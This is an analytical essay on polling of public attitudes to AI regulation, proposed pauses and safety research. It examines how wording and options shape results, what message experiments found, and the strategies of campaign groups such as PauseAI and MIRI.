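The two polls' totals look almost identical, but nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Among people who did so in each poll, 75 per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, against 65 per cent of AP-NORC's. Other pollsters found totals both below and above the overall Pew and AP-NORC figures. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 per cent among 6,594 people in March, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent. A ten-point difference between two polls may therefore reflect only the wording or the sample.

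People can think AI is moving too fast without asking for a particular policy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of 1,397 adults polled in March thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier, and 13 per cent thought it was doing enough. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 per cent preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

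Support is higher still for specific safety measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers a July poll of 1,690 adults. In the poll, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish safety test results, 89 per cent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

Later that month Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed safety test. The poll appears to be part of Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Voice of the People chose the proposals it asked about because they had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so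 broad agreement was likely. In another survey, which The Fulcrum reported, 74 per cent of respondents supported a federal AI agency, including 81 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans.

Americans are using AI more but liking it less. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent in a year, while the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

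### How the options shape the answer

The clearest evidence on options comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, which favours regulation, asked the same people to choose between several pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | More popular option | Less popular option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules or no regulation | Rules, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
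| Safety rules or a temporary ban | Rules, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| A local data centre with no AI rules, or none | No data centre, 57% | Data centre, 21% |
| A local data centre with AI rules, or none | Data centre, 47% | No data centre, 38% |

Sixty-three per cent of voters supported the ban over no regulation, but only 21 per cent supported it over safety rules. At least 42 per cent therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety rules. These voters might support a ban if Congress kept rejecting milder laws.

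The wording of the options in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also matters. The "ban" was a moratorium that would make it illegal to build more powerful systems "for the time being", until more research had proved them safe, so someone who chose it may have wanted the halt, the research or both. The rules option named two dangers it would prevent, AI helping to make bioweapons and AI escaping human control, while the ban option named none, which may have raised support for the rules. The institute also recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, a less reliable method than the random selection that Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac use.

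People agree more readily with a statement that mentions no drawback or alternative. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to the temporary ban that only 21 per cent preferred to rules. Another statement, that Congress should address the risk of losing control, won 84 per cent agreement, but it began with the claim that the risk was serious. When the institute asked about government safety testing and included the critics' arguments as well, support was 59 per cent.

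Offering a middle option also reduces support for a ban. When Quinnipiac asked how the government should treat AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 38 per cent of respondents chose a ban, 45 per cent chose compulsory disclosure and 11 per cent chose no regulation. If the only options had been a ban or no regulation, some of the people who chose disclosure would probably have chosen the ban.

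Polls that ask about a halt on its own therefore find much higher support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both policies, although they conflict. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and over two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. The proposal combined a pause, new rules and a ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show which parts they supported.

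The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These findings are compatible because someone can want companies to develop ordinary AI slowly and never build superintelligence.

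People also change their answers when a survey mentions a cost. *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* (FiftyPlusOne) describes a survey in which nearly a third of people who supported a local data centre changed their minds when told it would add $5 a month to household costs. At $50 a month, only a third still supported it. Support for caution can remain high even when a question mentions a drawback. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

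Pollsters seldom offer safety research as a separate choice. When AP-NORC listed possible priorities for the government, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control and protecting workers as extremely or very important, but AP-NORC did not ask whether to spend money on learning how to keep control. The Future of Life Institute came closer by asking who should decide how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies building it. People who want scientists to decide would presumably accept paying for the evidence those scientists need, though the institute did not ask about this.

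### Experiments with messages

Researchers can test whether warnings change people's minds by randomly assigning some people to read a warning and others a neutral text. Polls can't show this, because worried people may seek out warnings. If 50 per cent of the neutral group and 58 per cent of the warning group support a pause, the warning probably added about eight points, provided the groups are large enough.

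In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, questioned Americans before and after showing them news articles or videos about the danger of extinction from AI. Their support for a pause rose. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and an answer given minutes after watching a video may not last.

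Critics of extinction warnings had argued that talk of doomsday would draw attention away from present problems such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. They had published their analysis plan beforehand, which limits the temptation to report only the results that suit a theory.

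Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more overall. This is good evidence that one fear does not push out the other. However, politicians have limited time and money, so extinction could still displace other issues in a parliament. The study also measured only concern, not support for particular laws.

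In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes little effort.

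None of these experiments measured whether a warning makes people want safety research. A direct test would show one group a warning and another a neutral text, then ask both to divide a fixed sum among ban enforcement, testing of AI systems, research on controlling them and unrelated public services. The fixed sum would stop people from simply approving of everything. Varying the options as well as the message would need four groups. Researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change in support for an option that about half of people favour.

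### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. People who want campaigners to talk less about extinction take this as a sign that the message is failing.

The fall is real only if pollsters asked comparable people the same question both times. A change of question or sample could account for much of it, since even similar questions about the pace of AI drew results from 57 to 71 per cent in spring 2026. The foundation also found that 70 per cent wanted humans to keep control of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in concern.

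Pollsters who repeated their own questions mostly found steady or growing worry. Quinnipiac recorded more people expecting harm, and Rutgers found that the share angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. These questions were not about losing control of AI, so they do not disprove the reported fall in worry about it. But in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, more than four in five voters agreed with statements about that risk, even if the wording encouraged them to. The figures of 67 and 36 per cent are too uncertain to guide a campaign.

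### Poll answers and political pressure

Answering a poll takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything, so politicians pay more attention to people who will change their vote, give money or fill a public meeting. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared Americans' preferences on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the government later did. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect once they accounted for those of wealthy people and organised interest groups. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

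AI fits the pessimistic reading so far. Large majorities wanted more regulation in 2025 and 2026, but Congress has passed none of the main safety bills. Many people also have views on AI in general but not on particular decisions. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 56 per cent said they did not know enough to answer. Of the rest, about twice as many trusted the government as the company.

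Voters can care about an issue without ranking it among their top concerns. Harrison pointed out in 2023 that fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, but equally few named Medicare or Social Security, the public health and pension programmes for older people. Few politicians would conclude that they could safely cut either programme. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent of respondents expected AI to become a more important issue.

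Public opinion can quickly become pressure, as it has in the dispute over data centres. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent the following summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61 per cent opposed to new centres in their area, up 12 points since early spring, and noted that New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a June poll in which only 24 per cent of Pennsylvania voters approved of their governor's handling of data centres. The state had adopted new rules for the centres by the time the results came out in July.

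### Does fear harm the technology?

People who advise on warning the public disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argues that fear will hold back useful AI as it held back nuclear power. He thinks people exaggerated the dangers of reactors and so lost a valuable source of energy.

The polls partly contradict him. Given the choice, frightened voters mostly prefer rules to a ban, and many of them use AI and see benefits in it, whereas European shoppers saw much less use for GM food. Opinion on AI in health care was almost evenly split in Quinnipiac's poll, with 45 per cent expecting more harm and 43 per cent more good. But rules can hold back a technology too. Safety oversight made American reactors far more expensive to build, without any ban. So the popularity of regulation shouldn't reassure someone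 who thinks the rules will be badly designed.

An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, argues the opposite, that preventing a disaster protects the technology. If people turn against AI after a catastrophe, developers who resist safeguards are risking their own future. The nuclear example supports this argument as well as it supports Ng's, because the accident at Three Mile Island strengthened opposition and brought stricter rules. The June survey also suggests that an accident before any regulation existed might lead to a ban, since voters preferred a ban to no regulation by more than three to one.

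In this argument, developers need safety research to prevent the disaster. The argument's weakness is that a problem in one field can cause alarm about another. Mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against GM food, though the two were unrelated, so a scandal elsewhere could still hurt a well-run AI industry.

### Which danger should campaigners talk about?

Harrison advises AI protesters to stress injustice. Harrison argues that people rarely join a movement because of a calculation about future risk, but do act when they can see a wrong and someone responsible for it. Protesters should therefore say that a few executives admit the danger and keep building without asking anyone else. Harrison also recommends looking for allies, such as artists who object to companies training AI on their work, and politicians in office. The GM campaigners had support from Green ministers, while no party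 in power supported a pause on AI in 2023.

This message can draw on public distrust of the industry. In Verasight's poll, 43 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. But none of the experiments above compared an injustice message with a risk message, so the advice still rests mostly on the history of other movements. The advice also has a drawback for anyone who wants research, because a safety study can't resolve the complaint that nobody consulted the public, just as Swiss field trials couldn't settle objections to seed patents.

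Choosing allies is difficult for campaigns on AI. Concern about AI crosses party lines, and 39 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle it well. A campaign that ties itself closely to one party could lose some of its cross-party support, but it can't pass a law without politicians.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should begin with harms closer to home than extinction, because psychological barriers make it hard for people to act on such a remote danger. The Social Change Lab's trial supports them on willingness to act. Supporters of this approach also compare PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI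 because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march.

Local harms may bring more people into the opposition without making them care about advanced AI. Annenberg's pollsters interviewed mostly the same people in the spring and summer of 2026, and 93 per cent of the first group took part again. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but views of AI in general barely changed, and 68 per cent still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Quinnipiac offered only electricity costs, water use and noise as possible reasons for opposing a data centre, so its results don't show whether any opponents were also worried about the AI it would run.

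Extinction warnings can also work on a smaller audience. ControlAI, a campaign group, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Lawmakers who agree to a private briefing have time to follow a long argument, unlike most people who glance at a headline. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, so a campaign could warn some audiences about extinction and others about present harms.

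### Asking for a halt

PauseAI wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that worked for two decades on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI, is more pessimistic about research. In 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its main aim became persuading governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI thinks campaigners who believe that only a halt would work should say so, because asking for something milder would mislead people about the danger.

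Majorities back a pause in AI development when pollsters ask about it alone, and YouGov found in 2023 that this support held up fairly well under different wordings. But most people choose safety rules when pollsters offer those too. A government could therefore win over many people who sympathise with a halt by passing a testing law.

Popularity also doesn't show whether PauseAI and MIRI are right. If testing rules would not prevent a catastrophe, the 66 per cent who prefer them are mistaken, and a campaign may reasonably try to change their minds. If the rules would be enough, a halt would deprive people of useful technology for little extra safety. Voters have little evidence about which is true, and neither side's slogans provide any.

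A demand for a halt could help moderate campaigners even if it fails. Harrison cites studies of climate and animal rights movements in which disruptive protests increased support for more mainstream groups, though nobody has shown the same for AI. The demand might also frighten off allies inside the companies, many of whom work on safety. A halt that lasted until research had proved more powerful systems safe would give governments much more reason to pay for that research than a halt with no such condition. The version preferred to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent included this condition.
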